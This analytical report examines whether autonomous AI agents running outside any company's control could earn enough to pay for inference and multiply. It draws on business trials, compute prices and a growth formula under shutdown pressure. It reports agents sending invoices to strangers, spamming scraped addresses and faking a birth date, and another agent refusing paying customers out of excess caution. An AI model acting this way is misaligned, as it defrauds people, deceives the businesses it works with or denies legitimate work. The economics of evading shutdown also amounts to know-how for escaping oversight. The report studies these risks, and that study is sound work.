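0.5^((*t*/*T*)^0.7)

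The 0.7 reflects an estimate that agents are most likely to fail early in a task and become somewhat more reliable after that. An agent with a *T* of 40 hours would complete half its week-long jobs. Stakenborg estimated that if a second AI checked its work before delivery, the pair could earn $2 million to $3 million a year. But they would complete a 160-hour, month-long plan only 16% of the time. Stakenborg therefore considered them a nuisance rather than an existential threat, unless new models became much better at staying on track.

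The income estimate looks too high. It assumes clients would keep paying $6,000 for a week's work, the price a person would charge in Stakenborg's model, but competition between agents would probably push the price far lower. The limit on planning may not last long. Stakenborg expected *T* to reach 10 hours in September 2026 and 40 hours in November 2027. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had already reached up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would pass 40 hours in early 2027.

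Stakenborg also treated setting up the business as a 160-hour plan. With a *T* of 27 hours, the formula gives a 9% chance of success per attempt, and about a 61% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed. However, METR's tasks mostly involve software, and an agent that can complete a 27-hour programming task might be much worse at finding clients.

A hidden population could also improve by switching to better models. Stakenborg pointed out that a profitable system could buy access to new models, and a system that used open-weight models could download each new release. Either way, it would not need to train its own models, which weakens Ngo's objection that it would have to match the progress of the leading companies with far less compute. But its competitors and the people trying to shut it down could use the new models too.

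An upgrade might therefore make the system more dangerous to people with poor defences without bringing it any closer to overtaking anyone. When a large bank buys better protection, for example, a small business with outdated software is no safer.

Surviving systems could also be useful to a more capable system that escaped later. They might already have working accounts, suppliers who ask few questions and people willing to take instructions from software. This is more speculative. A highly capable system could probably arrange these things for itself, and the survivors might have no reason to share them. Investigators who were already watching the survivors might also notice the new system.

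Qu and colleagues argue that even a few self-sustaining agents could matter. They point out that early malicious software, botnets (networks of hacked computers under one person's control) and blockchains all began on the fringe and had lasting effects. These examples show that something rare can become important, but they leave out the fringe software that disappeared, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

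A population that did limited harm might help if it persuaded people to prepare for something worse. *Personality Self-Replicators* calls such agents a possible rehearsal for larger threats. Segerie was unsure whether a convincing warning would come before it was too late. If the agents did honest work and paid their bills, people might see no reason to act. One participant in the 2024 discussion gave only about a 60% chance that people would respond cautiously enough to hunt down and shut down all autonomous AIs.

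### The facts in dispute

Both the prediction that such a system would fail and the prediction that it would become dangerous depend on the answers to these questions:

- How much more would a hidden seller pay for inference than a company running the same model, and how much less would clients pay for its work?
- How close to the cost of inference would competition push the price of agents' work, once companies had paid their staff, taxes and investors?
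- How many machines capable of running a strong model can a customer rent or buy without anyone finding out who is in control?
- As a population grows, does it become easier to detect faster than it can replace the copies it loses?
- How long a plan can an open-weight model carry out without a person to check its work, when the plan includes finding clients and dealing with suppliers?
- Would hidden agents improve faster than the people defending against them, including those with little money for security?
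- Do models become able to support themselves before or after they become expert hackers or AI researchers?
- Would people try to shut down a population that was not causing obvious harm?

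## Can AI agents run a business at a profit?

The dispute about competition assumes that an AI can run a business competently. The best agents can do so in simulations, where customers turn up without any effort by the seller. An AI-run shop in Anthropic's offices also began to make money, with a lot of help from people. But in 2026 two companies, Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs, gave agents real money and left them to find customers among strangers, and all of the businesses lost money.

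### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a simulation in which a model runs one vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. If it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. The model searches the internet for suppliers, orders stock by email, moves it from a storage room to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the season, the weather and the day of the week. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

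Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, built into the simulation some of the problems it had met when running real vending machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try to substitute worse goods. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for expensive refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the model has to keep track of its plans for a long time.

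In late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of $15,515 over five runs. Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,182, and GPT-5.6 Terra came tenth with $7,343. The best score has been rising by about $822 a month. According to Andon Labs, the leading models use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by haggling or looking for other suppliers.

Chinese models were about 111 days behind Western ones but improving faster. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so that lag gives a rough idea of how soon a system outside any company's control could do as well in the simulation. A strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's balance, according to an Andon Labs estimate cited by Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the scores.

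These results are good evidence that a model can keep a simple business going for a year, but much weaker evidence that it could start one, because the simulation provides a machine, a storage room, a way to take card payments and customers who want snacks. In the real trials, customers were the hardest thing to find.

Inference also costs little compared with the simulated income. A model writes 60 million to 100 million tokens in a run. At an assumed price of $10 per million, those tokens would cost $600 to $1,000, which Astra's balance could cover many times over. But when agents sold to real strangers, inference often cost more than they earned.

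The main version of the simulation has no rival sellers. In a variant called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and get into price wars, much as the skeptics would expect of competing agents.

### Anthropic's office shop

In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. Employees of Andon Labs restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler, so Claude's orders never went to an outside company.

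The shop lost money. Its steepest loss came after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted one too. Claude bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without looking up the cost. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind, though six cans cost $15 online. It also charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free.

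Claude also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were almost all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claude said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. People noticed that mistake because they were watching the experiment, but a self-sustaining AI could keep making it until it ran out of money.

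By December 2025, loss-making weeks had become rare, and the business had expanded to New York and London. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's account of this second phase, attributes the improvement to newer models, better tools and stricter procedures. The shop ran first on Claude Sonnet 4 and then on Sonnet 4.5. Its stock system showed what it had paid for each item, and it could collect payment before placing an order. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claude to research cost and delivery time before giving a quote. This raised prices and lengthened waits, but it made the quotes realistic.

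Anthropic also added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, to manage the shopkeeper as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thought the shop might have started making money despite Cash's management. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses.

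That is a problem for Stakenborg's estimate that a pair of AIs could earn millions of dollars a year, because the estimate relies on the second AI to catch the first one's errors. A checker based on a different model might do better. A separate agent that designed and ordered branded clothing was more useful than the boss, probably because its job did not overlap with the shopkeeper's.

The shop was never independent. Claude could not make payments itself, so a person checked each purchase. People also delivered the goods, filled the shelves and stepped in when the agents' dealings with customers went wrong. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague told them that a US law of 1958 forbids such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claude offered an employee $10 an hour to act as a security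 guard, well below California's minimum wage. While staff were voting on a name for the boss agent, Claude mistakenly announced that one of them had been elected as the real chief executive, and Anthropic had to step in.

Customers can also cause losses by demanding free goods. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try the shop in their newsroom. The reporters talked the agent into giving away all its stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Staff at Anthropic had gradually tired of pressing for deals, which the company gave as one reason for the improvement. An AI that sold to the public would keep meeting customers who still pressed for deals.

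### A shop and a café open to the public

Andon Labs next tried selling to the public. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, on a three-year lease. Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, received $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. According to an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot, the balance had fallen to $60,000 by September and revenue was far below the cost of the model's tokens.

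The stock included board games, paperbacks, soap dispensers and a few snacks and drinks. On a sunny weekday afternoon, the reporter was the only customer. To buy a can of root beer, the reporter had to pick up a telephone and order it from Luna, although a human clerk stood at the counter. When a journalist from *IEEE Spectrum* spoke to that clerk, Felix, about an hour into a shift, two people had come in and neither had bought anything.

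Luna tracked deliveries and wrote to suppliers while the staff did the physical work. Felix called Luna a "decent manager" that was flexible about time off, but also said it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. When Luna sent Felix to check something in the back, Felix sometimes stayed on the sales floor to avoid leaving it empty. Luna also kept mistaking an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking Felix to remove it.

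In August the shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended the dismissal after issuing several warnings, but people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). Luna had also forgotten the policy it wrote, and someone had to remind it (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). A business with no person in charge would have nobody to give such reminders.

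Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026, managed by a Google Gemini agent called Mona, which had a budget of $21,000. Mona handled much of the preparation well. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Human baristas made and served the food and drink.

By 12 May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Mona had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to stop selling sandwiches. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought the cause was the limited amount of text the model could consider at once. When an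 old order dropped out of that text, Mona no longer had a record of it.

Set-up costs could reasonably explain the café's lack of profit in May, but they are a less convincing explanation after seven months. In November the café still made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*). On those days the café would not have made a profit even if the coffee, premises and baristas had been free.

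Still, an AI that needed to cover its own costs probably wouldn't open a café. It could sell something online without paying rent or staff. The shop and the café are better evidence of how well AI agents can manage a business than of whether they could support themselves. Both agents could do a lot of the paperwork a business requires, but they had poor memories and chose or ordered stock badly.

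### Fifteen online businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), published on December 5, 2026, comes much closer to testing a self-sustaining AI. The agents came up with their own businesses, built them and sold to strangers over the internet. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses, starting each one with $1,000.

The businesses ran on Pion, Andon Labs' platform for companies managed by AI agents. Each had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments through Stripe, web hosting, a browser and an email address. The agents could also start other agents to help them. The businesses launched on November 30 and ran for 77 hours (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

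The rules banned cold outreach, meaning messages to people who had not asked for them. The agent had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something customers could not get just by asking a chatbot. Andon Labs did not allow human help.

All 15 businesses lost money:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
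| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Together they made 12 sales, took in $825.91 and lost $2,742. They must therefore have spent about $3,570, and their revenue covered less than a quarter of that. These figures leave out the cost of running the models for 77 hours, so the real losses were larger.

Astra came first because it spent the least. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, and Andon Labs concluded that it had won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". An agent that spent none of its starting money would have beaten all three models. Astra interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away people who were ready to pay, including a Santa actor who was available in time. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business and filed 21 requests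 for human help.

Fable was the only model that sold steadily. Its Rescheck Desk sold four energy-code reports, which builders need for permits, for a total of $316. The business lost $134, so it must have spent about $450. Same Day Funeral Programs took in slightly more, $338 from two sales, but made the largest loss of the 15. Two other Fable businesses, Santa Picked Up and Translated by Tomorrow, made five sales between them for less than $45 in total.

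Every sale in the trial came through Google Ads. Of the people who clicked on Fable's ads, 1.7% bought something, whereas Faisal gives about 4% as typical for human-run businesses. At 4%, with the same clicks and average sale, Fable would have taken in about $1,640 against the roughly $1,710 it spent, so its five businesses would have nearly covered their costs, excluding compute and the expense of filling the extra orders. That is the best support in the results for Andon Labs' view that models are getting close to running a profitable business.

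The models also differed in what they would do to open an account. Neon completed tasks that the other two passed to a human, and it twice entered a made-up birth date in a sign-up form. Fable refused to give a false birth date because that would be "a false statement about identity". Neon also promised customers things it did not yet have.

An agent with no person behind it would be unable to use many websites if it refused to accept terms of service or invent personal details. Inventing the details would let it start sooner, but a later check might expose them as false. Whether a model refuses depends on its training, so a different model might not.

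### Invoices, spam and no revenue

Bottleneck Labs gave its agents fewer rules. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the first of its two trials, from July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not have to start a business, because the company gave it a working iPhone app, along with $350, a Mac computer and 24 hours. The prompt was "Grow this business as much as possible, now." The agent could use unlimited tokens, which Bottleneck Labs paid for.

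The agent made some sound changes to the app's code, then spent most of the day trying to promote the app. It could not post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products. Login errors kept it from placing ads with Apple and Meta. It emailed the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome and got permission to promote the app on the group's forum. A bot check then blocked it, so it asked the founder to write the post, and the founder agreed.

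The agent also had trouble paying for things. The bank's system for issuing virtual cards had a fault, so the agent could not get a security code. A second card stopped working when the login session expired, and the agent then signed in with the wrong email address and found an empty wallet. The web browser also once used up all the computer's memory, which the agent did not notice, and it lost three hours to the crash.

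As the deadline approached, the agent changed the price six times and finally made the app free. It sent many unwanted emails to people who had tested the app. It also arranged to spend $99.50 on 50 paid testers, with an incentive to buy the app, to make the figures look better. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs put the total loss at $447. Only $99.50 of that came out of the agent's balance, and most of the rest presumably went to inference.

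Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) repeated the experiment with seven agents running on different models. Each had $300, a computer, a bank account, a Stripe account, an email address and 72 hours. The tools now included a browser that could handle bot checks. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

The agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors to their websites. The only money they took in was $5, which the agent running on Grok 4.5 had paid itself. The agents spent about $360 of their own money, and Bottleneck Labs paid around $2,800 for inference. If the agents had paid for inference themselves at a steady rate, their combined $2,100 would have run out after about two days.

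Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the trial, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. GPT-5.6 Sol sent 20 messages offering to repair companies' web pages within 48 hours and got no replies. The most active agents did the most damage. Grok collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from public discussions on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and sent them offers to rewrite their CVs. One recipient started a public thread to ask whether anyone else was getting these messages, which were arriving about three times a day.

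The agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 began with a more useful product. It checked public software projects for problems, sent their owners free reports and offered a more thorough check for a fee. One programmer tried it and recommended it online in exchange for a free report. But few people responded, and the agent's email services began to block it. It then sent 50 invoices, for $49 to $599 each and $12,350 in total, to people who had not ordered anything. In its written reasoning, it called this "a legitimate sales action". The Grok agent sent another $81 worth of invoices after it reached its own email limit.

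When Bottleneck Labs learned of the complaints, it stopped the agents and cancelled all the invoices, so we don't know whether billing strangers would have been profitable. The Qwen agent's invoices averaged $247, and the average agent used about $400 of inference, so two payments might have covered that cost. But recipients could have demanded their money back, and Stripe could have closed the account. The complaints began within the three days of the trial, which supports the view that fraud gives people a reason to look for an AI.

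### How much the losses prove

Three days is a very short time to start a business, because advertising costs money immediately while regular customers and good reviews take longer to arrive. Some of the MMM-Bench businesses might have covered their costs after a few months. Rescheck Desk looks like the best candidate because it had already made four sales of a specialised product. The shop and the café ran for months and still lost money, but they also had premises and staff to pay for.

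A deadline can also change what an agent does. With 77 hours left, an agent gains little from building a reputation, and an advertisement that takes two weeks to earn back its cost will lose money. Astra's caution made sense under those conditions. An agent with a monthly server bill could not survive by doing nothing, because its balance would keep falling. The short deadline may also have encouraged some of the spam, since an agent with one day left loses little if its email account is closed tomorrow.

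The ban on cold outreach in MMM-Bench may have prevented some sales, because many new businesses find their first clients by writing to them. But the agents in Bottleneck Labs' second trial wrote thousands of emails and earned nothing. The comparison isn't exact, since the two tests used different models and many of the emails were plainly spam. Still, it would be surprising if the ban alone explained 15 losses out of 15.

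The season could have affected the results in either direction. MMM-Bench took place in the weeks before Christmas, when people buy more gifts but sellers also compete harder for their attention. A business such as Santa Picked Up would have needed a different product in January.

Five businesses per model is also too few to rule out occasional success. If one in ten such businesses would make a profit, and their results were independent, a trial of 15 would include no profitable business about 21% of the time (0.9^15). A small chance of success could matter for a system that copies itself, because it could abandon the failures and repeat whatever worked. But profits from the few successes would have to cover the losses from all the failures, and no business in MMM-Bench covered even its own costs.

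The trials were in some ways easier for the agents than running a business on their own would be. People gave them starting money and working bank accounts, and Bottleneck Labs' agents did not have to pay for inference. MMM-Bench also used only closed models, whereas an AI on a rented server would probably have to use an open-weight model and might do worse.

The testers also have their own interests. In September 2026, Andon Labs began inviting outside users to join the waiting list for Pion, the platform it used for MMM-Bench. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop except to market the company. The published losses don't make the platform look good, which is a reason to trust those figures. The claim that agents are close to making a profit is more convenient for Andon Labs, and it depends mainly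 on one model's 11 sales.

### A result that would settle it

A convincing trial would make the agent pay the normal price for its own inference, from the same account that receives its income. It would also charge the agent for any work people do for it, such as delivering goods, fixing a login or answering a complaint. Otherwise the business could look profitable only because its testers work for it without pay.

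The trial would also have to run longer than the starting money could last. In Bottleneck Labs' second trial, inference cost an average of about $133 per agent per day. At that rate, an agent with $1,000 and no income would last just over a week. If it still had at least $1,000 after six months, with no new money from its testers, the starting balance could not explain its survival.

Testers should count only money from strangers who want the product, and only after those customers have had time to ask for refunds. Even if fraud counts as income under OpenAI's original threshold, a payment that the bank reverses a month later can't pay for a server. An agent whose accounts close after each round of complaints would also have to show that it can replace them.

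Testers would need to start many businesses and report the results of all of them, because a few in a group of 100 might make money by luck, for instance from one unusually large order. The testers could then check whether the businesses that were profitable in the first three months stayed profitable in the next three. If most did, without anyone telling the agents what to sell or rescuing them, that would be strong evidence that agents can support themselves, at least until competitors copy the idea.

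If Fable's businesses had covered their advertising and fees but not their compute costs, they would still not have been self-sustaining. Their survival would then depend on how cheaply they could run the model.

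## What a copy costs to run, and when copies multiply

A copy can pay a provider for each request it sends to a model, or rent processors and run an open-weight model itself. In late 2026, renting processors to run a leading model would cost a single copy almost fifty times as much as paying per request.

### Buying inference or renting processors

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. According to Moonshot's model card, it has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), of which 104 billion are active at a time. Moonshot and the reseller OpenRouter charge $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to the cloud company Thunder Compute.

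Bottleneck Labs' second trial gives a rough idea of how many tokens a business would use. In 72 hours, its seven agents read 274 million tokens and wrote 7.2 million. At the same rate, one agent would read about 391 million and write about 10 million in 30 days. That would cost about $1,330 at K3's prices, compared with about $4,000 for the models Bottleneck Labs used.

Nearly 90% of the $1,330 would go toward reading text. The agents took 27,053 actions, such as opening a web page or sending an email, and read about 10,000 tokens for each one, because an agent typically rereads its instructions and recent history at every step. The bill would be lower with a provider that charged less for repeated text. But most of these agents were idle for much of the trial, and a busier agent would cost more to run.

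To run K3 itself, a copy needs enough memory for the whole model, including the parts that are idle. The weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, and Thunder Compute puts the total requirement at about 1.56 terabytes. The rental marketplace Vast.ai notes in *Kimi K3* that one server with eight Nvidia B300 processors is enough. A B300 cost $10.85 an hour on November 28, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, eight would cost about $62,500 for 30 days.

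Older processors would not save much money. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3 would need at least 20 of them, which in practice means three servers of eight. At $2.95 per processor an hour, the 24 processors would cost about $51,000 a month. They would also be less efficient, because an H100 has to convert K3's compressed weights before it can calculate with them.

A weaker model is cheaper to host. Kimi K2.6 and K2.7 each fit on one server of H100s. A much smaller model could run on a single card with 96 gigabytes of memory. Such a card typically rented for about $1.40 an hour in mid-November, according to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*. Even with K3's level of compression, it could hold at most about 190 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as K3 has.

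| Set-up | Price | Cost for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Small model on one 96-gigabyte card | About $1.40 an hour | About $1,000 |
| Kimi K3 from a provider, with the token use of Bottleneck Labs' trial | $3 per million tokens read, $15 per million written | About $1,330 |
| Kimi K2.6 or K2.7 on eight H100s | $2.95 per processor an hour | About $17,000 |
| Kimi K3 on eight B300s | $10.85 per processor an hour | About $62,500 |

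Buying inference is so much cheaper because a provider's customers share the same processors, while a lone copy would leave most of a server idle. About 47 agents like those in the trial would have to share the B300 server to bring the cost per agent down to a provider's price. One AI could run 47 agents on different jobs, but a single blocked payment would stop them all.

A new customer may also pay more than the market price. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, but the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Customers who commit for a year get a lower rate. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a one-year H100 contract cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026. At that rate, eight H100s would cost about $165,000 for the year, and sellers typically want a quarter of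 that, about $41,000, in advance.

The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows that H100s available without a long-term contract sold out from February to April 2026. A copy that lost its server in those months might have been unable to get another, even if it had enough money.

### The growth condition

Whether copies multiply depends on four quantities:

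- *r* is the average copy's monthly revenue, after refunds.
- *c* is its monthly running cost, including inference, servers, advertising and fees.
- *K* is the cost of setting up a new copy, including any deposits and the money it needs before its first sale.
- *d* is the closure rate, the share of copies lost in a month to blocked accounts, shutdowns or bankruptcy.

Suppose there are *N* copies. Together they make a monthly profit of *N*(*r* − *c*). If they spend all of it on new copies, they can afford *N*(*r* − *c*)/*K* of them. In the same month, *dN* copies close. Subtracting the losses and dividing by *N* gives the population's monthly growth rate:

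growth ≈ (*r* − *c*)/*K* − *d*

Suppose each copy earns $1,500 a month and spends $900, a new copy costs $2,000, and 20% of copies close each month. A population of 100 makes $60,000 a month in profit, which pays for 30 new copies. Since 20 copies close, the population grows by 10% a month and doubles in about seven months. If monthly revenue per copy drops to $1,200, the profit pays for only 15 new copies, and the population shrinks by 5% a month even though each copy that stays open still makes money.

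Equivalently, copies multiply when the average copy makes more over its lifetime than a replacement costs. At a closure rate of 20% a month, a copy lasts five months on average. In that time it makes $3,000 in the first case, enough for one and a half replacements, and $1,500 in the second, which is less than the cost of one.

A population can therefore withstand more closures if its copies are more profitable or cheaper to replace. With the same running and set-up costs, these are the revenues at which it would hold steady:

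| Closure rate per month | Average life of a copy | Profit needed per month | Revenue needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 months | $100 | $1,000 |
| 10% | 10 months | $200 | $1,100 |
| 20% | 5 months | $400 | $1,300 |
| 50% | 2 months | $1,000 | $1,900 |

To keep the population steady, each copy must earn a monthly profit equal to the closure rate, *d*, multiplied by the set-up cost, *K*, so set-up costs matter as much as closures. If each new copy had to pay a month's rent on a B300 server in advance, *K* would be at least $62,500. At a monthly closure rate of 20%, each copy would then need a profit of at least $12,500 a month.

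### Surviving without multiplying

In the example with a 20% closure rate, a copy that earns less than $900 a month eventually runs out of money. Between $900 and $1,300, a copy covers its costs, but the population shrinks. The population grows only when copies earn more than $1,300.

OpenAI's 2023 threshold required a model to both survive and replicate, so the middle range would not clearly meet it. A shrinking population could still last for years. At $1,200 a month, 100 copies would fall to about 54 after a year and to one after about seven and a half years.

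### What the formula leaves out

New copies take time to start earning. If each one needs a month to find customers, it has to cover $900 in running costs before its first sale, which raises *K* to $2,900. Growth in the first example then falls from 10% a month to less than 1%. With a two-month delay, the population shrinks by about 4% a month.

The formula also describes averages, so it doesn't reliably predict what happens to a single copy. A copy making $600 a month needs about 3.3 months to save $2,000. If it has a 20% chance of closing each month, and loses its savings when it does, it has about a 48% chance of lasting that long. So an AI that started as one copy would probably die out before it could pay for a second, even though the formula predicts growth. Its chances would be much better if someone gave it enough money for ten copies.

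Closures may also come all at once. If a population had a 20% chance each month of losing every copy in one sweep, its average closure rate would still be 20%, but after a sweep no copies would be left to replicate. Closures are more likely to coincide if the copies share a provider, a payment service or a pattern of behaviour that investigators can recognise.

Finally, *r* would probably fall as the population grew and copies competed for the same customers. In the example, growth stops once revenue per copy drops from $1,500 to $1,300.

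### What the business trials imply

In Andon Labs' 77-hour trial, businesses run by Claude Fable 5.2, the model that sold the most, took in an average of $140 each and spent about $342, not counting inference. Over 30 days at the same rate, each would take in about $1,300 and spend $3,200. Inference at K3's prices would add $1,330 in spending, bringing the loss to about $3,200 a month. At that rate, the $1,000 that each business started with would last about nine days.

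If *r* is below *c*, the population can't grow, because every copy would go bankrupt even if nobody ever shut one down.

To break even, the average Fable business would need about three and a half times as much revenue with no increase in spending. Replacing copies at the closure rate and set-up cost in the example would cost only another $400 a month. On these figures, making a profit is a much bigger obstacle than replacing lost copies. Even with free inference, the average business would have lost money, because advertising and other expenses came to more than twice its revenue.

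Scaling 77 hours up to a month is crude, since some of the spending paid for one-off set-up and the ads might have improved with practice. But the result depends heavily on having customers, as the simulated vending machine shows. GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into $15,515 in a simulated year. Subtracting the initial $500 and an assumed $1,000 for inference leaves a profit of almost $1,200 a month. If another machine cost only $500 to start and came with its own customers, the population could more than triple in a month.

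### Cheaper inference, dearer processors

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) puts the average fall since 2023 at about 47% a quarter.

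These figures apply to a fixed level of performance, but a business may need increasingly capable models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and found that quality-adjusted prices fell much more slowly, by about half in a year. The cost of completing a task stopped falling because newer models that reason at length used more tokens, which offset the lower price per token.

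The two findings are less contradictory than they look. A copy that always did the same simple job could keep switching to cheaper models and might save nearly as much as Roodman and Bye measured, but one whose customers expected work as good as the latest models could produce would have to keep upgrading, and its cost per job might hardly fall. Zhu's result is probably the better guide for a business with strong competitors. However, the estimated yearly change in price shifted substantially when Zhu left out tests whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data.

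Renting processors has not become cheaper in the same way. In 2026, token prices fell while processor rents rose, as Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported. Phillips attributed the cheaper tokens to open models and to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. One likely reason for the higher rents is that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*

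So depending on a provider has become cheaper, and doing without one has become more expensive. Rents can also jump. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia H200 rose 14.7% in the last full week of November. If the copies in the first example spent their whole $900 on rent, an increase of that size would cut the population's growth from 10% a month to about 3%.

Low token prices may not last either. Phillips argues that AI companies spend more than they can charge, and that the gap is growing. If so, investors are in effect paying part of every agent's bill, including that of any agent with no person in charge.

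### Why lower costs need not mean higher profits

Lawful competitors also pay less when inference becomes cheaper. What a copy gains therefore depends on how far the price of its work falls. Suppose that $700 of the $900 running cost in the first example is for inference, and that inference becomes 13 times cheaper. The running cost then drops to $254 a month. With the set-up cost and closure rate unchanged, the result could be any of these:

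| Price of the copy's work | Revenue | Profit | Monthly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not change | $1,500 | $1,246 | 42% |
| Falls by as many dollars as the running cost | $854 | $600 | 10% |
| Falls by the same percentage as the running cost | $423 | $169 | −12% |

In the last case, cheaper inference makes the population shrink. Each copy still keeps 40% of its revenue as profit, but that profit is now too small to replace lost copies, because setting up a company and opening accounts costs as much as before. To get back to $600 a month, each copy would have to sell about three and a half times as much work.

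Customers can also keep the savings by running cheap models themselves. Phillips reported that businesses are using more AI, but their spending on it is growing much more slowly than before. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, said the companies that use AI most are slowing their spending fastest. These companies are used to relying on AI, so they might otherwise have been good customers for an agent's work.

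There may also soon be far more agents for sale. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that processors produced over about two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of the most capable agents at once, or about 1.9 billion on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye don't know whether demand will keep up. If it doesn't, *r* would fall for everyone, and a copy that couldn't advertise openly or offer a contract might lose its customers first.

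Cheaper inference does help a copy last longer on its savings. With $1,000 and no other expenses, an agent that spent $1,330 a month on inference would last about three weeks. If inference became 13 times cheaper, the same $1,000 would last almost ten months. The agent still wouldn't be self-sustaining, but it would have much more time to find a product that sold, and a small donation could keep it going for most of a year.

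### How far behind open-weight models are

The gap between open-weight and closed models affects how well a copy could compete if it had to avoid the companies that sell closed models. Whether the gap is narrowing depends on the measure. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares scores on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which the gap narrowed from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months. But Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into its own index, once put the average lag at three months and now puts it at four months for the period since January 2026.

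The gap looks wider on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results may better reflect the gap a paying customer would notice. The paper also found that the gap had been smallest in January 2025.

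Even a four-month lag could make a copy miss the most profitable part of the market. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 66% a quarter. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competition and better technology bring the price down. At that rate, the cost would fall by about three-quarters in the four months before an open-weight model caught up. A copy using that model could do the work, but it would be competing with many others already doing it cheaply.

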